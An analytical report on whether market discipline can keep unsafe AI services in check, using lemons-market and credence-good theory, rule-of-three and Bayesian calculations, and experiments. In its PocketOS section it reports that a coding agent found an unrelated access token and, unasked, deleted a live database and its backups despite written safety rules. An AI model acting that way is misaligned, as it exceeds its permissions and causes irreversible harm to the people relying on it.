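# How buyers judge AI product safety when harms are rare, delayed or unattributable

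## What a buyer of an AI service can observe

Market discipline is the pressure that buyers put on sellers by choosing among them. Buyers leave a seller whose product disappoints and tell others, so over time poor sellers either improve or go out of business. Buyers of AI services exert this pressure too. A firm that pays for an automated assistant learns much of what it knows about the assistant from its own results, and it can switch to another seller. It is less clear that the same pressure can keep unsafe AI services off the market, because the worst failures may be rare, may surface long after the sale, or may leave no evidence that links them to one product.

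Suppose a furniture retailer is choosing between customer-service agents from two vendors. Each agent is software that uses a language model (a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce text) to answer shoppers' questions, and it can also act, for instance by booking a delivery or paying a refund. Before signing, the retailer can compare price per conversation, reply speed and contract terms, and put a few dozen test questions to each agent. After three months with one of them, the retailer can also count the conversations that ended without a human stepping in, read a sample of transcripts, and track complaints, refunds and customer ratings.

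There are other things the retailer will probably never see. A shopper who believes a wrong answer about a warranty has no reason to complain, and a fraudster who talks the agent into giving out another customer's address will not report it. The retailer also does not find out how the agent it turned down would have handled the same shoppers, or what its own agent would do in unusual situations that have not come up yet, where a disaster is most likely.

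Even a large firm that measures carefully ends up with averages. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025) describes field experiments at an online retail platform, where the researchers worried that AI-written material might mislead shoppers into purchases they would regret. They tracked returns for a year after each purchase, along with the ratings customers chose to leave. Return rates fell by 3.9% where the platform used generative AI for product descriptions and by 11.4% where it did so for marketing messages. The researchers treat these figures as useful but imperfect evidence that satisfaction had not dropped. That caution seems right, since a shopper who never notices an error won't return the product because of it, and one dangerous answer in a million would not noticeably change the return rate.

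### Search, experience and credence qualities

Economists classify product qualities by when buyers can judge them. Nelson (1974), in *Advertising as Information*, restated his 1970 distinction between search and experience qualities. Buyers can check search qualities by inspection before paying; Nelson's example is the style of a dress. They can judge experience qualities, such as the taste of a brand of canned tuna, only by using the product. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence goods, whose quality buyers cannot judge well even after use.

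Since then, economists have used the term "credence good" in two ways, as *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) explains. Some use it where the buyer does not know what he needs but can tell whether the result helped. After a repair, for example, a motorist knows that the car runs again but not whether it needed all the new parts. Others use it where the buyer knows what he wants but cannot tell, even after the purchase, whether he got it, as with tuna from boats that spare dolphins. Safety in an AI service is mostly of the second kind. The retailer wants an agent that will not leak data or give dangerous advice, and after a year with no known incidents it still cannot be certain that it has one.

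Tuna appears as an example of both an experience good and a credence good, which suggests that the labels belong to attributes rather than whole products. *The Economics of Consumer Information Acquisition* (1980), a survey of economic research, recommends applying them that way. A single AI service then has qualities of all three kinds. Its price and speed are search qualities. Its everyday accuracy is an experience quality, since customers given wrong delivery dates call to complain within the week. Its tendency to fail catastrophically on very rare occasions is a credence quality.

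Everyday accuracy is somewhat hard to judge from experience. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) reviews research on how people respond to hallucinations, the fluent but false statements that language models sometimes produce. In one experiment, people who searched with a language model reported a more satisfying experience even when their decisions were less accurate. In another study, adding explanations to an AI system's answers led people to rate the answers as better, ask fewer follow-up questions and rely more on wrong answers. A retailer that judges its agent by customer ratings may therefore be measuring its fluency rather than its accuracy.

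Nelson gives the retailer a reason to doubt vendors' safety claims. Once buyers know that Pepto-Bismol is a stomach remedy, he argues, the claim that it is the most soothing one carries no information, because its maker would have an incentive to say so even if it were the least soothing. "Our agent is safe" is uninformative for the same reason. Nelson does think that advertising informs buyers indirectly. Brands that people buy again gain the most when people remember their names, so heavy advertisers tend to be the better buys. But that argument assumes that repeat purchases depend on quality, and a buyer who cannot perceive the quality will renew whether it is good or bad.

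Evidence from ordinary consumer goods suggests that price is a weak guide too. A 1980 report from the US standards body now called NIST summarised three studies that compared prices with ratings in consumer-testing magazines. The mean rank correlation between price and quality was 0.36 in one period and 0.27 in another, where 1 would mean that the more expensive product was always better. Those ratings came from laboratory tests. Nobody has a comparable score for the rare failures of AI agents, and there is no obvious reason to expect price to track safety any better than it tracks quality in consumer goods.

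### Akerlof's lemons market

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) is the standard account of a market in which sellers know the quality of the goods and buyers do not. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2001), in its account of that year's economics prize, ranked the article as probably the most important single contribution to its field. Akerlof's example is the used car. The owner has driven it and knows whether it is a lemon, American slang for a bad car. The buyer cannot tell, so good and bad cars sell at the same price. That price is too low for the owners of good cars, who keep them, so most of the cars on sale are lemons.

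The same thing can happen with AI agents. Say that a good agent costs its seller 70 to supply and is worth 100 to a buyer, while a bad one costs 30 and is worth 40. If buyers could tell them apart, both would sell, with a gain of 30 on each good agent and 10 on each bad one. Now suppose that buyers know only that 60% of the agents on offer are bad. The most that a buyer who goes by averages will pay is

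$$0.4 \times 100 + 0.6 \times 40 = 64.$$

At a price of 64, good sellers lose 6 on every sale, so they leave. Buyers realise that only bad agents remain, and the price falls to 40. Bad sellers still make 10 per sale, so they stay. With a hundred sellers making one sale each, the forty who left would have created 1,200 of value and the sixty who stay create 600, so the market loses two thirds of the value it could have produced. This result depends on the mix of agents, because if at least half were good, the average value would be 70 or more and good sellers could cover their costs.

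In Akerlof's own example the outcome is worse, because nobody buys a car even though every car is worth more to the buyers than to its owner. He assumes that quality varies evenly between 0 and 2. Owners value a car at its quality, and buyers value it at one and a half times its quality. At a price $p$, only the owners of cars with quality below $p$ will sell, so the average car on offer has quality $p/2$. Buyers value that car at $3p/4$, which is less than the price, whatever the price is.

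The problem is worse for AI agents than for used cars because a car's owner is stuck with the car he has, whereas a vendor decides how much to spend on testing and safeguards. Akerlof observes that when buyers judge by a market average, the returns to good quality go mostly to sellers as a group. In the example, a vendor would spend an extra 40 to turn its bad agent into a good one, but this would raise the average worth of a hundred agents by only 0.6.

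Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) apply the lemons model to AI systems in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?*, using experiments where people choose from a pool of good and bad systems. They argue that users often cannot verify an AI system's quality either before or after use.

### What repeat purchase has to accomplish

A defender of markets will object that the buyers in the numerical example never learn anything. If buyers instead discovered an agent's quality after a month and could recognise its seller again, a good seller who stayed in the market would lose 6 on each sale in the first month, but could then charge up to 100 and make up to 30. A bad seller would make 34 on each sale in the first month and at most 10 afterwards. This would give good sellers a reason to stay and bad sellers a reason to improve.

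The claim to test is that repeat purchase and word of mouth remove bad sellers or make them better. Nelson calls the decision whether to buy again the "major control" that consumers have over experience qualities, and he adds the recommendations of relatives and friends. Akerlof points out that a brand name lets disappointed customers retaliate by no longer buying that brand. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, study markets in which only the threat to end the relationship enforces a promise, and later research on reputation works out when such a threat is strong enough. Klein and Leffler's example of a quality that can be enforced this way is the taste of a hamburger, which a court would have trouble measuring but a customer can judge after one bite.

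For safety there is no equivalent of the first bite, and the claim holds only if four conditions do:

1. The harm happens often enough. If an agent fails badly in one conversation out of 100,000, a retailer with 2,000 conversations a month should expect to see such a failure about once in four years.
2. The harm shows soon enough. A retailer that renews its contract every twelve months cannot take into account bad warranty advice that comes to light in the third year.
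3. Someone can trace the harm to the seller. If customers' card details turn up for sale, the leak may have come from the agent, the payment system or an employee.
4. The harm falls on the buyer. A loss that the retailer never feels does not enter into its choice of vendor.

When a retailer's AI agent promises the wrong delivery date, the shopper calls the next day, the transcript shows what the agent promised, and the retailer pays for a second van. Market discipline ought to work reasonably well for failures like this, which are frequent, immediate, easy to trace and harmful to the buyer of the service. But a harm that lacks any one of these features can leave the renewal decision unchanged. Even a frequent, immediate and easily traced harm may not affect renewal if it falls entirely on someone other than the buyer.

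Word of mouth helps mainly with the first condition. A failure that one retailer meets every four years happens about once every two days across a thousand retailers of the same size. Akerlof noticed something similar in American chain restaurants, which stood mostly along highways between cities. Few of their customers knew the area, so they relied on the chain's name instead. But word of mouth works only if the retailers who meet a failure notice it, trace it and are willing to talk about it, and the others listen. A working paper of the FTC, the US consumer-protection and competition agency, concludes from earlier studies that shoppers do little outside research on all but the most expensive durable goods, and rarely consult independent sources. Part of the reason is that they already have their own past experience to go on. A corporate purchasing department presumably does more research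 than a household, but it is just as tempted to trust its own good experience.

### The supply chain and who bears the harm

Most AI services involve at least two firms on the selling side, though this report has so far treated the seller as one. The provider builds the model. The deployer builds or runs a service on top of it, such as the customer-service agent, and the buyer pays for that service. The service can also harm outsiders who are party to none of these contracts. One firm can fill two of these roles. For example, a retailer that builds its own agent directly on a provider's model is both deployer and buyer.

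Each firm in the chain knows things that the next firm cannot easily observe. In *Agentic AI and Hallucinations* (2025), a theoretical model of the chain, the deployer affects quality through its choice of AI model and the effort it puts into verification, for instance by having a person check the answers. Both cost money, and a retailer cannot easily observe either. Like the motorist, the retailer does not know whether its shoppers' questions require the stronger model and may not be able to tell which one it got. The paper also assumes that users differ in how much a false answer hurts them. Some need reliable answers, while others, who may be using the service for fun, treat an error as a nuisance. The care a deployer takes therefore depends partly on who else is buying. A dissatisfied retailer may also switch to another deployer that uses the same provider's model and has the same fault.

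Who is harmed also depends on the chain. Buyer harm is loss to the paying customer, here the retailer, such as refunds paid in error, staff time or a corrupted order book. Third-party harm falls on people outside the sale. These include the retailer's own shoppers, because they did not choose the agent and do not pay the vendor. The retailer pays for a service its shoppers receive, and some of their losses come back to it as refunds, lawsuits and lost business. If a fraudster uses the agent to cheat a stranger, the retailer may bear very little of the loss.

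How much has to come back before the buyer cares? The earlier numbers give an answer if the 60 that separates a good agent from a bad one is all expected harm, and if buyers can now tell the two apart and pay what each costs to supply. The safe agent costs 40 more and prevents 60 of harm, so it is worth having. If a share $s$ of the harm lands on the retailer, the safe agent saves it $60s$, and it will pay the extra 40 only when

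$$60s > 40, \quad \text{that is, when } s > \tfrac{2}{3}.$$

A retailer that bears half of the harm would have to spend 40 on safety to save 30, so it knowingly picks the unsafe agent. Better information would solve Akerlof's problem, but it would not change this retailer's choice.

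## How buyers judge safety today, and what they learn from visible failures

Before signing, an organisation choosing an AI service knows the seller's name and can look up benchmark scores (results on standardised tests), pilot the service on some of its own work, and ring other customers. It can also send the seller a security questionnaire, which asks how the seller stores data, limits access and deals with breaches. All of this helps the organisation tell a competent service from a poor one, but it reveals little about rare failures.

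Benchmark scores are a doubtful guide even to everyday performance. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor discuss GPT-4, an older OpenAI model that reportedly scored in the top 10% on the US bar exam. They think this is very weak evidence that it could practise law, because the exam emphasises recall of subject matter, which language models are good at, over skills that are harder to test. They argue that the only sure way to find out whether an application is useful is to build it and try it with professionals under realistic conditions.

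That is an argument for pilots, and one of their examples shows what a pilot can catch. The company Epic had a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in internal validation, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing the model had partly been inferring the diagnosis from the treatment. A pilot on live patients should expose such an error fairly soon, because sepsis is common in hospitals. But a three-month pilot would very probably miss a failure as rare as the furniture retailer's one conversation in 100,000.

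References and questionnaires have a different weakness, which is that the seller influences both. The seller usually picks the customers who will vouch for it, and those customers know only how the product has performed for them on average. The seller also writes its own answers to the questionnaire. Erlei and colleagues point out that providers gain by reporting favourable facts and omitting unfavourable ones, and that model cards, in which developers describe a model's abilities and limits, vary widely in how informative they are. Buyers can still use a questionnaire to rule out a seller that has no access controls.

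Jeremy Crane's April 2026 post, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, is one buyer's account of a purchase that went wrong. Crane founded PocketOS, a small company whose software handles reservations and payments for car-rental firms. He had bought Cursor, a tool in which an AI agent writes and runs code. Anticipating the reply that he should have chosen something better, he writes that he was using the flagship model, at the most expensive tier, in the most heavily marketed tool of its kind. He had also written explicit safety rules into his project's settings, and Cursor's documentation advertised guardrails against destructive actions.

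So Crane relied on brand, price and the seller's safety claims. Nelson's argument about stomach remedies is a reason to doubt such claims, and price is a weak guide to quality in consumer goods. Crane was writing in anger and defending himself, so he may have left things out, and one founder's account cannot show how purchasing departments in general rank safety. His case does show that a buyer can care about safety, pay the top price and still have no good way to check what he is getting.

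### The case for market discipline

Someone who trusts markets can accept all of this and still argue that checking before purchase matters less than what happens afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor make one of the best cases for this view. They expect a growing share of human work to consist of controlling AI systems, which means monitoring them, limiting their access and specifying their tasks. They expect market forces to cause this shift because, they write, "Poorly controlled AI will be too error prone to make business sense."

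The idea is that the firm using an AI system pays for the system's errors. If the retailer has to check every refund its agent pays, the agent saves no labour. If the retailer doesn't check and the agent overpays, the retailer loses money. Either way, the retailer has a reason to buy a more controllable agent. It only has to notice which product leaves it better off, so it doesn't need to understand the model or have a regulator define "controllable".

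This addresses frequent errors. For rarer and larger ones, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a system has to perform reliably where less is at stake long before organisations let it make consequential decisions. They imagine a robot told to get paperclips from the shop as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it, and it would never be given a more important job. If buyers do give AI systems responsibility in this order, they can avoid a disaster without first witnessing one, because low-stakes failures come first and screen out the dangerous products.

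There is some evidence that organisations are cautious. Narayanan and Kapoor compiled a list of about 50 uses of machine learning to predict what individuals will do, such as commit a crime or make an insurance claim. Most still relied on simple statistical techniques that are decades old. Narayanan and Kapoor give safety as a major reason, since it is hard to anticipate how a more complex model will behave in use.

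Narayanan and Kapoor's best evidence linking safety to commercial success comes from self-driving cars, and they believe the link is causal. Waymo reportedly has a strong safety culture, and it leads the industry in safety outcomes. Cruise put its cars on the road more aggressively, had worse outcomes and was set to shut down in 2025. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which had a notoriously lax safety culture. Critics have accused Tesla of using its customers as beta testers, and it faces lawsuits and regulatory scrutiny. Narayanan and Kapoor leave open how much this will hurt the company.

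Four companies are a small sample, and market discipline only partly explains what happened to Cruise. According to the essay, Cruise fell behind in large part because it lost its licence. Passengers did not have to work out which driverless taxi was safer, because a licensing authority did it for them. Narayanan and Kapoor describe the role of regulation here as "small but helpful". It looks larger to me, because Cruise's customers might have kept riding if there had been no licence to revoke, though nobody can test that.

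Narayanan and Kapoor also qualify the line about business sense. They write that market forces will provide an adequate incentive to prevent accidents "in many cases", and that safety regulation should fill the gaps. They list industries, including steamboats, mining, meatpacking and early aviation, where competition made safety worse until regulators stepped in. Companies in those industries could push the costs of poor safety onto others, and customers found safety hard to assess. They also contrast transport with social media. After a crash, it is fairly easy to blame the product, and the maker's reputation suffers at once. Researchers still dispute which harms social media feeds have caused, and market pressure on those companies has been correspondingly weak. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others social media.

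### The PocketOS deletion

The April 2026 loss at Crane's company, PocketOS, belongs in the same category as transport. It was immediate and obvious, and it fell on the firm that had bought the tool. Anthropic was the provider, since the agent ran on its model Claude Opus 4.6. Cursor was the deployer, PocketOS was the buyer, and Railway hosted PocketOS's data.

On Friday 24 April the agent was doing a routine job in PocketOS's staging environment, a separate copy of a system where developers test changes, when it hit a mismatch in login credentials. According to Crane, it then searched for an access token (a string of characters that works as a password for software), found one in an unrelated file, and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway. Nobody had asked it to delete anything. The volume held the live database and its backups, and the deletion took about nine seconds.

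On Saturday morning, people arrived at rental counters to collect cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. The most recent backup Crane could restore was three months old. He spent the day helping his customers rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

He also published his account, which drew more than 6.8 million views within days, according to Leib (2026) in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*. More than thirty hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover the data. On the Sunday, Railway's chief executive got in touch, and the company restored the data within thirty minutes from its disaster backups. Within days, Railway also changed its product to give customers 48 hours to undo a volume deletion sent by software. Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI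 wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a post on the company's blog, that such deletions had taken effect at once, while customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website had always had 48 hours to undo it.

Market discipline worked quickly here. A customer suffered a loss and complained in public, and a seller fixed the defect for everyone. The size of the audience probably helped, and a small firm whose post nobody read might have waited longer. The fix came from the hosting company rather than from either of the firms that supplied the AI. It limits the damage any agent can do on Railway, but this agent might still do something similar on another host.

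Even here the parties disagreed about who was at fault. Crane blames Cursor for guardrails that failed, calls Railway's failures arguably worse, and puts off the question of Anthropic's responsibility. He writes that Railway's tokens all carry full powers, and that he had no idea the one he created only to manage web addresses could also delete data. Abdelwahab replies that Railway does offer narrower tokens, but concedes that the sign-up steps made the broadest one the easiest to get. Railway's chief executive described the cause to ABC News as a "rogue customer AI" with a fully permissioned token. After the deletion, the agent listed the safety rules it had broken, which Crane presents as a confession. The list is weak evidence about causes, because a language model asked to explain an action will write something plausible whether or not it matches what happened inside the model.

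Crane now knows to check what a token can do and to keep backups somewhere else, but he still doesn't know whether a rival coding agent would have been safer, which he would need to know to reward a better seller. His post lists earlier accidents involving Cursor, including one in December 2025 after which a member of Cursor's team acknowledged a critical bug in a mode meant to restrain the agent. This list can't give a failure rate without the number of jobs Cursor completed safely, and there is no matching list for its competitors.

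The accident didn't put him off AI either. Leib quotes him as "still extremely bullish on AI", and he said he would go on using it every day. This may be sensible if the agents save his company more than occasional accidents like this one cost it. Market discipline can work without buyers giving up AI, but some of them have to move from worse sellers to better ones, and to do that they have to be able to tell which sellers are better.

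The case also shows a weakness in the argument that organisations extend trust step by step, because doing so protects a buyer only while the buyer controls what the system can reach. PocketOS had given the agent a low-stakes job in a test environment, much as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. The agent reached the live database from there using a token that Crane did not know was dangerous.

### An experiment with constant feedback

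Crane had one agent and one accident, whereas Erlei and colleagues gave 330 online participants ten simulated AI systems to choose from. Each participant made thirty decisions, ten in each of three tasks: judging whether a skin lesion looked cancerous, whether to approve a loan, and whether a hotel review was genuine. For each decision, participants could answer themselves or delegate to one of the systems. They were told after every decision whether it had been right, which is far more feedback than most buyers get. A correct answer earned 30 coins, which converted into a small cash bonus.

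Depending on the group, three, six or nine of the ten systems were bad. A good system was right 90% of the time and a bad one 15%. The researchers did not tell participants how many were bad, only that the share would stay constant. Some participants saw only the systems' names, while others also saw a label rating each system's accuracy as high or low. All the good systems had high labels, but so did a third of the bad ones, to represent products that do well in tests and badly in use.

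These numbers determine when delegating pays. With three bad systems, one picked at random is right with probability

$$0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.15 = 0.675.$$

Based on earlier studies, the researchers assumed that people working alone would be right about 55% of the time, so delegating is the better choice. The table gives the corresponding figures for the other pools and shows how much the labels raised earnings. Each task has ten decisions, so a gain of 30 coins means one more correct answer per task.

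| Bad systems out of ten | Chance that a random pick is right | Chance that a pick with a high label is right | Extra coins per task with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 67.5% | 80.6% | 36.4 |
| 6 | 45.0% | 65.0% | 23.8 |
| 9 | 22.5% | 33.8% | 8.0 (not statistically significant) |

Participants who saw only names learned little. They delegated somewhat more over time when bad systems were rare and somewhat less when bad systems were common, but these adjustments were far too small. The researchers also asked them twice in each task how many of the ten systems were bad. Their guesses were too high when three were bad and too low when six or nine were, and did not significantly improve.

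The worst pool, with nine bad systems, gives the clearest evidence that participants made poor use of the results they saw. They could expect to lose by delegating, with or without labels, yet the two groups together delegated about a third of their decisions. Someone who delegated ten times would have seen only two or three correct answers.

Labels helped participants choose better systems but did not make them better judges of when to delegate. Participants with labels delegated about as often as those without. When the number of bad systems rose from three to six, participants without labels earned about 39 fewer coins per task. Participants with labels who faced six bad systems earned only about 14 fewer coins than the unlabelled group that faced three, so the labels made up for nearly two thirds of the loss. With nine bad systems, three out of every four high labels belonged to a bad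 system, and the labels no longer helped much.

A further group of 30 people faced nine bad systems and one good one, with full disclosure that let them identify the good one with certainty. They earned 91.4 coins more per task than participants who saw only names. Yet they delegated just 57.7% of their decisions, although deciding alone made sense only for people who expected to be right at least 90% of the time. The researchers estimate that this lost them around 20% of what full delegation would have earned. They suggest overconfidence, a wish to stay in control and lingering distrust as explanations, but did not test them. A vendor that could prove its product was good would still lose much of the business that the proof should win, so it would have less reason to pay for that proof.

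None of this tests repeat purchase, because the researchers replaced the pool after every round, so participants could not use their experience of a system to choose or avoid it later. They could learn about the market as a whole but not about a particular seller. If the same systems had stayed in the pool, a few tries would usually have been enough to identify a bad one, since two wrong answers in a row are about 72 times as likely from a bad system as from a good one. The researchers also fixed prices and sellers' behaviour, so no bad seller could lose money and leave.

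The experiment is therefore weak evidence that reputation fails. It fits a buyer who is new to a crowded market and has only a general impression of how good AI products are. Real buyers are often somewhere in between. The retailer knows its vendor by name, but the vendor can change the underlying model from one month to the next, which makes experience with the old one less useful. Erlei and colleagues also note that they defined bad systems by accuracy and data quality, and suggest that if systems differed in safety instead, users might underestimate the risk even under full disclosure.

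### When nobody reveals the right answer

In an earlier experiment, described in *Algorithmic Advice as a Credence Good*, Biermann, Horton and Walter (2022) gave 1,263 people an estimation task with advice from an algorithm but no feedback. They found that participants could not verify the algorithm's quality even after using it, which is what makes such advice a credence good. This was true even though nothing in this setting was rare or delayed and the user bore the consequences of every mistake.

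The revised version, *Advised by an Algorithm* (Biermann, Horton and Walter, 2025), describes the task in detail. In each of sixteen rounds, participants saw an image with between 942 and 3,084 dots and had a minute to guess the number. They then saw the algorithm's estimate and could change their guess. The algorithm counted the dots in three patches near the edge of the image and scaled up, but the dots were denser in the middle, so its estimates were consistently too low.

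One group got no further help. A second group saw how the algorithm worked, with the three patches marked on the image. These participants relied on the algorithm less, which suggests that they noticed the problem, but they had nothing better to replace its advice with. Their guesses did not improve and may have got worse. A third group learned the correct number after every round, and its guesses improved. A fourth group got both the explanation and the answers, and did no better than the first group.

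The 2025 version is more cautious about calling algorithmic advice a credence good, and moves that analysis to an appendix because such results depend heavily on the task. The answers may also have helped participants without teaching them anything about the algorithm, since those who knew the last image's true count could use it as a starting point for their next guess. The group with no help had good reason to rely on the biased advice, because the algorithm's estimate was better than the participants' own guesses in fourteen of the sixteen rounds.

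A fifth group of 302 people received both the explanation and the answers, but in every other round the dots were spread evenly, which made the algorithm accurate. They followed it more closely in those rounds. With enough information, people can learn where a tool works and where it doesn't. A retailer might likewise learn that its agent is reliable on deliveries but not on warranties, provided the retailer hears about the warranty mistakes.

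Biermann and colleagues recommend timely feedback wherever it is feasible. They say it is not feasible when a decision comes only once, or when consequences are unclear or take a long time to appear. Serious failures of AI services can involve all three. The retailer will still get feedback every day, but about delivery dates and refunds, and will be tempted to judge the agent's safety by it.

Whether that is a mistake depends on whether a system that would fail badly in important matters will fail in small ones first, as Narayanan and Kapoor's case assumes. If so, buyers can drive out unsafe sellers without ever seeing a disaster. Otherwise, a vendor can win renewals by improving everyday accuracy while spending nothing on preventing the failures its customers are unlikely to see.

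## Why trouble-free use says little about rare failures

If everyday errors give no warning of serious ones, a buyer has to judge an agent by its serious failures, and most buyers will not have seen any. After a three-month trial at 2,000 conversations a month, the furniture retailer has had 6,000 conversations without a serious failure. This is some evidence of safety, and whoever signed the contract will probably consider it good evidence. A short calculation shows how strong it is.

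### The rule of three

Assume that the agent has the same small probability $p$ of failing badly on every task, and that tasks are independent, so one failure makes the next no more or less likely. The chance of $n$ clean tasks in a row is then $(1-p)^n$. If $p$ were large, a long clean run would take a lot of luck. Statisticians usually draw the line at luck that would occur 5% of the time, so the largest $p$ that still fits the clean run solves

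$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{or} \quad n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3.$$

For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is very close to $-p$, which leaves

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Under the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after $n$ failure-free tasks is about $3/n$. The retailer's 6,000 clean conversations therefore rule out only failure rates above 1 in 2,000. To show a rate below 1 in 100,000, the retailer would need about 300,000 clean conversations, which would take twelve and a half years at its present volume.

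The 95% confidence level describes the method. If the true failure rate were 1 in 2,000 or worse, a trial of this length would be clean at most one time in twenty. The chance that this agent is better than 1 in 2,000 also depends on what the retailer had reason to believe beforehand, so it need not be 95%. Lowering the standard to 50% confidence does not help much, because the retailer would still need about 69,000 clean conversations to support a claim of 1 in 100,000. At 95% confidence, the same claim requires about 474,000 conversations in total if one failure occurs.

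These figures are all upper limits. An agent that fails once in ten million tasks would produce the same clean trial as one that fails once in 50,000, so a careful vendor can't use the trial to prove its quality, and the retailer can't use it to identify a careless vendor.

### Two vendors

However, a buyer only needs to know whether it has the better or the worse product, not the exact failure rate. Suppose vendor A's agent fails badly once in 100,000 tasks, vendor B's once in 10,000, and each failure costs the buyer $100,000. The buyer has one of these agents, doesn't know which, and initially considers them equally likely. The agent then completes 5,000 tasks without a failure.

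Bayes' rule says how far this should move its opinion. An agent of kind B gets through 5,000 tasks cleanly with probability $0.9999^{5000} \approx 0.607$, and one of kind A with probability $0.99999^{5000} \approx 0.951$. The probability that the retailer has B is now

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.607}{0.5 \times 0.607 + 0.5 \times 0.951} \approx 0.39.$$

So two and a half months of flawless service have lowered the retailer's estimate from 50% to 39%. The table extends this calculation, and its last column gives the share of B's customers who reach each point without a failure.

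| Clean tasks | Time at 2,000 a month | Chance that the vendor is B | B's customers with a clean record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2 weeks | 48% | 90% |
| 5,000 | 2.5 months | 39% | 61% |
| 13,900 | 7 months | 22% | 25% |
| 32,700 | 16 months | 5% | 4% |

Suppose the retailer's vendor charges $2 less per task than a rival that the retailer knows to be as safe as A. Over 5,000 tasks the retailer saves $10,000, and the saving appears in its accounts. If the vendor is B, the retailer can expect to lose $50,000 to failures over those tasks, compared with $5,000 with A. But the extra $45,000 is an average, and 61% of B's customers will have had no failures, so they will see only the $10,000 saving.

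B costs an extra $9 per task in expected losses, so the $2 discount is worth taking only if the chance that the vendor is B is below two ninths, or 22%. After 5,000 clean tasks the chance is still 39%, so the retailer should pay more for the safe rival. But if it stays for another reason, such as a contract it can't leave, the chance falls to 22% after about 13,900 clean tasks. A quarter of B's customers get that far, and from then on they have good reason to keep the vendor, although it is the wrong choice.

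Buyers learn much faster from failures than from successes here. A bad failure is ten times as likely from B as from A, so if one happened just after that point, the chance that the vendor is B would rise from 22% to about 74%. The retailer would then need roughly 25,600 more clean tasks to bring that chance back down to 22%. This is bad-news learning, in which only failures reveal much about quality, and periods without them slowly raise trust in good and bad vendors alike. Buyers eventually leave B, typically after their first $100,000 loss. Whether the threat of losing them makes B invest in safety depends on how much B earns before they leave.

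### What people make of a clean record

The retailer in the table is an ideal statistician, and real buyers may do worse. *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron, Weber and Erev, 2004) compared two ways of learning about a gamble. One group read the odds. The other group could press two buttons on a screen as often as they liked to see what each paid out, and then made one choice for real money. In one problem the options were a certain loss of 3 and a 10% chance of losing 32, which is slightly worse on average. Most people who read the odds took the certain loss, while most who pressed the buttons took the gamble.

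Part of the reason is that small samples often miss rare outcomes. Someone who presses a button seven times has a 48% chance of never seeing an outcome that comes up one time in ten. Fox and Hadar (2006), in *"Decisions from Experience" = Sampling Error + Prospect Theory*, argued that such misses explain the finding, and that people can hardly neglect a big loss they never saw. Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig (2018) later pooled many such experiments in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description–Experience Gap*. They found that the gap held up, but its size varied a good deal with the kind of problem, and small samples were a major cause but not the only one.

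The dispute matters less to buyers of AI services than to psychologists. The 61% of B's customers with clean records are like the person who pressed seven times, and they would misjudge B's safety even if they correctly weighed everything they had seen. Any tendency to neglect rare events would add to the error. However, the "rare event" in laboratory studies usually has a probability of about one in ten, with a few dollars at stake, and a purchasing department considering a $100,000 loss may not behave the same way. Buyers also read the news, and people tend to give too much weight to rare events they learn about from a description. A widely shared account like Crane's of the PocketOS deletion could therefore make buyers too cautious about one product while leaving them complacent about the rest.

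Buyers could in principle use near misses as evidence when failures are too rare to observe. For example, the retailer's agent might draft a message containing another customer's address, but the message fails to send because the shopper has closed the window. If there are ten near misses like this for each real failure, B produces one every 1,000 tasks and A one every 10,000. In 5,000 tasks, the retailer should expect about five from B, with less than a 1% chance of seeing none. A buyer who logged near misses could tell the vendors apart within months.

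People often treat a near miss as a success. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked people to judge a manager whose space mission had succeeded, failed, or escaped failure by luck. Participants rated the lucky manager much more like the successful one than like the one who failed, although the decisions were the same. In later work on hurricanes, the same researchers found that people became more careful if they thought "it almost happened" and less careful if they thought "it didn't happen". The unsent message would appear on the retailer's dashboard as a conversation that ended without a complaint.

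### Pooling what buyers know

A single buyer learns slowly because it has few tasks. If 1,000 buyers use A for 5,000 tasks each, and another 1,000 do the same with B, each vendor's agent completes five million tasks. The buyers would see about 50 failures from A and 500 from B. Chance would seldom move A's total by more than 15 or B's by more than 45, so anyone who saw both totals would know which vendor to avoid.

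A pool of seven buyers can be enough. If each has completed 5,000 tasks without a failure, they have 35,000 between them, more than a single buyer would need to bring the chance of B down to 5%. B would get through that many tasks without a failure only about 3% of the time. A trade association could pool the records in a shared spreadsheet, and incident-reporting schemes attempt something similar on a larger scale.

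Koh and Li (2025) argue in *Balanced Social Learning* that buyers can learn too fast. In their model, buyers choose between two products that differ both in quality and in how well they suit each person's taste. If early reviews of one product are very favourable, everyone may choose it and never find out that the other is just as good, which is a loss for those whom the other would have suited better. Learning from rare bad news avoids this, because a good product's reputation rises in small steps, so buyers with different tastes keep trying both products and discover the merits of each. This is a real benefit for retailers, who differ in what they want from an agent. But Koh and Li judge a market by where it ends up. When each failure costs $100,000, the losses along the way matter too, and they mount while buyers learn slowly.

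### What defeats pooling

Secrecy is the most obvious obstacle. A retailer whose AI agent has leaked customer data has good reasons, including legal ones, to keep quiet. Suppose vendor A's product has failed 50 times and vendor B's 500 times. If all of A's customers report their failures but only one in ten of B's do, each vendor has 50 failures on record and the two look equally safe.

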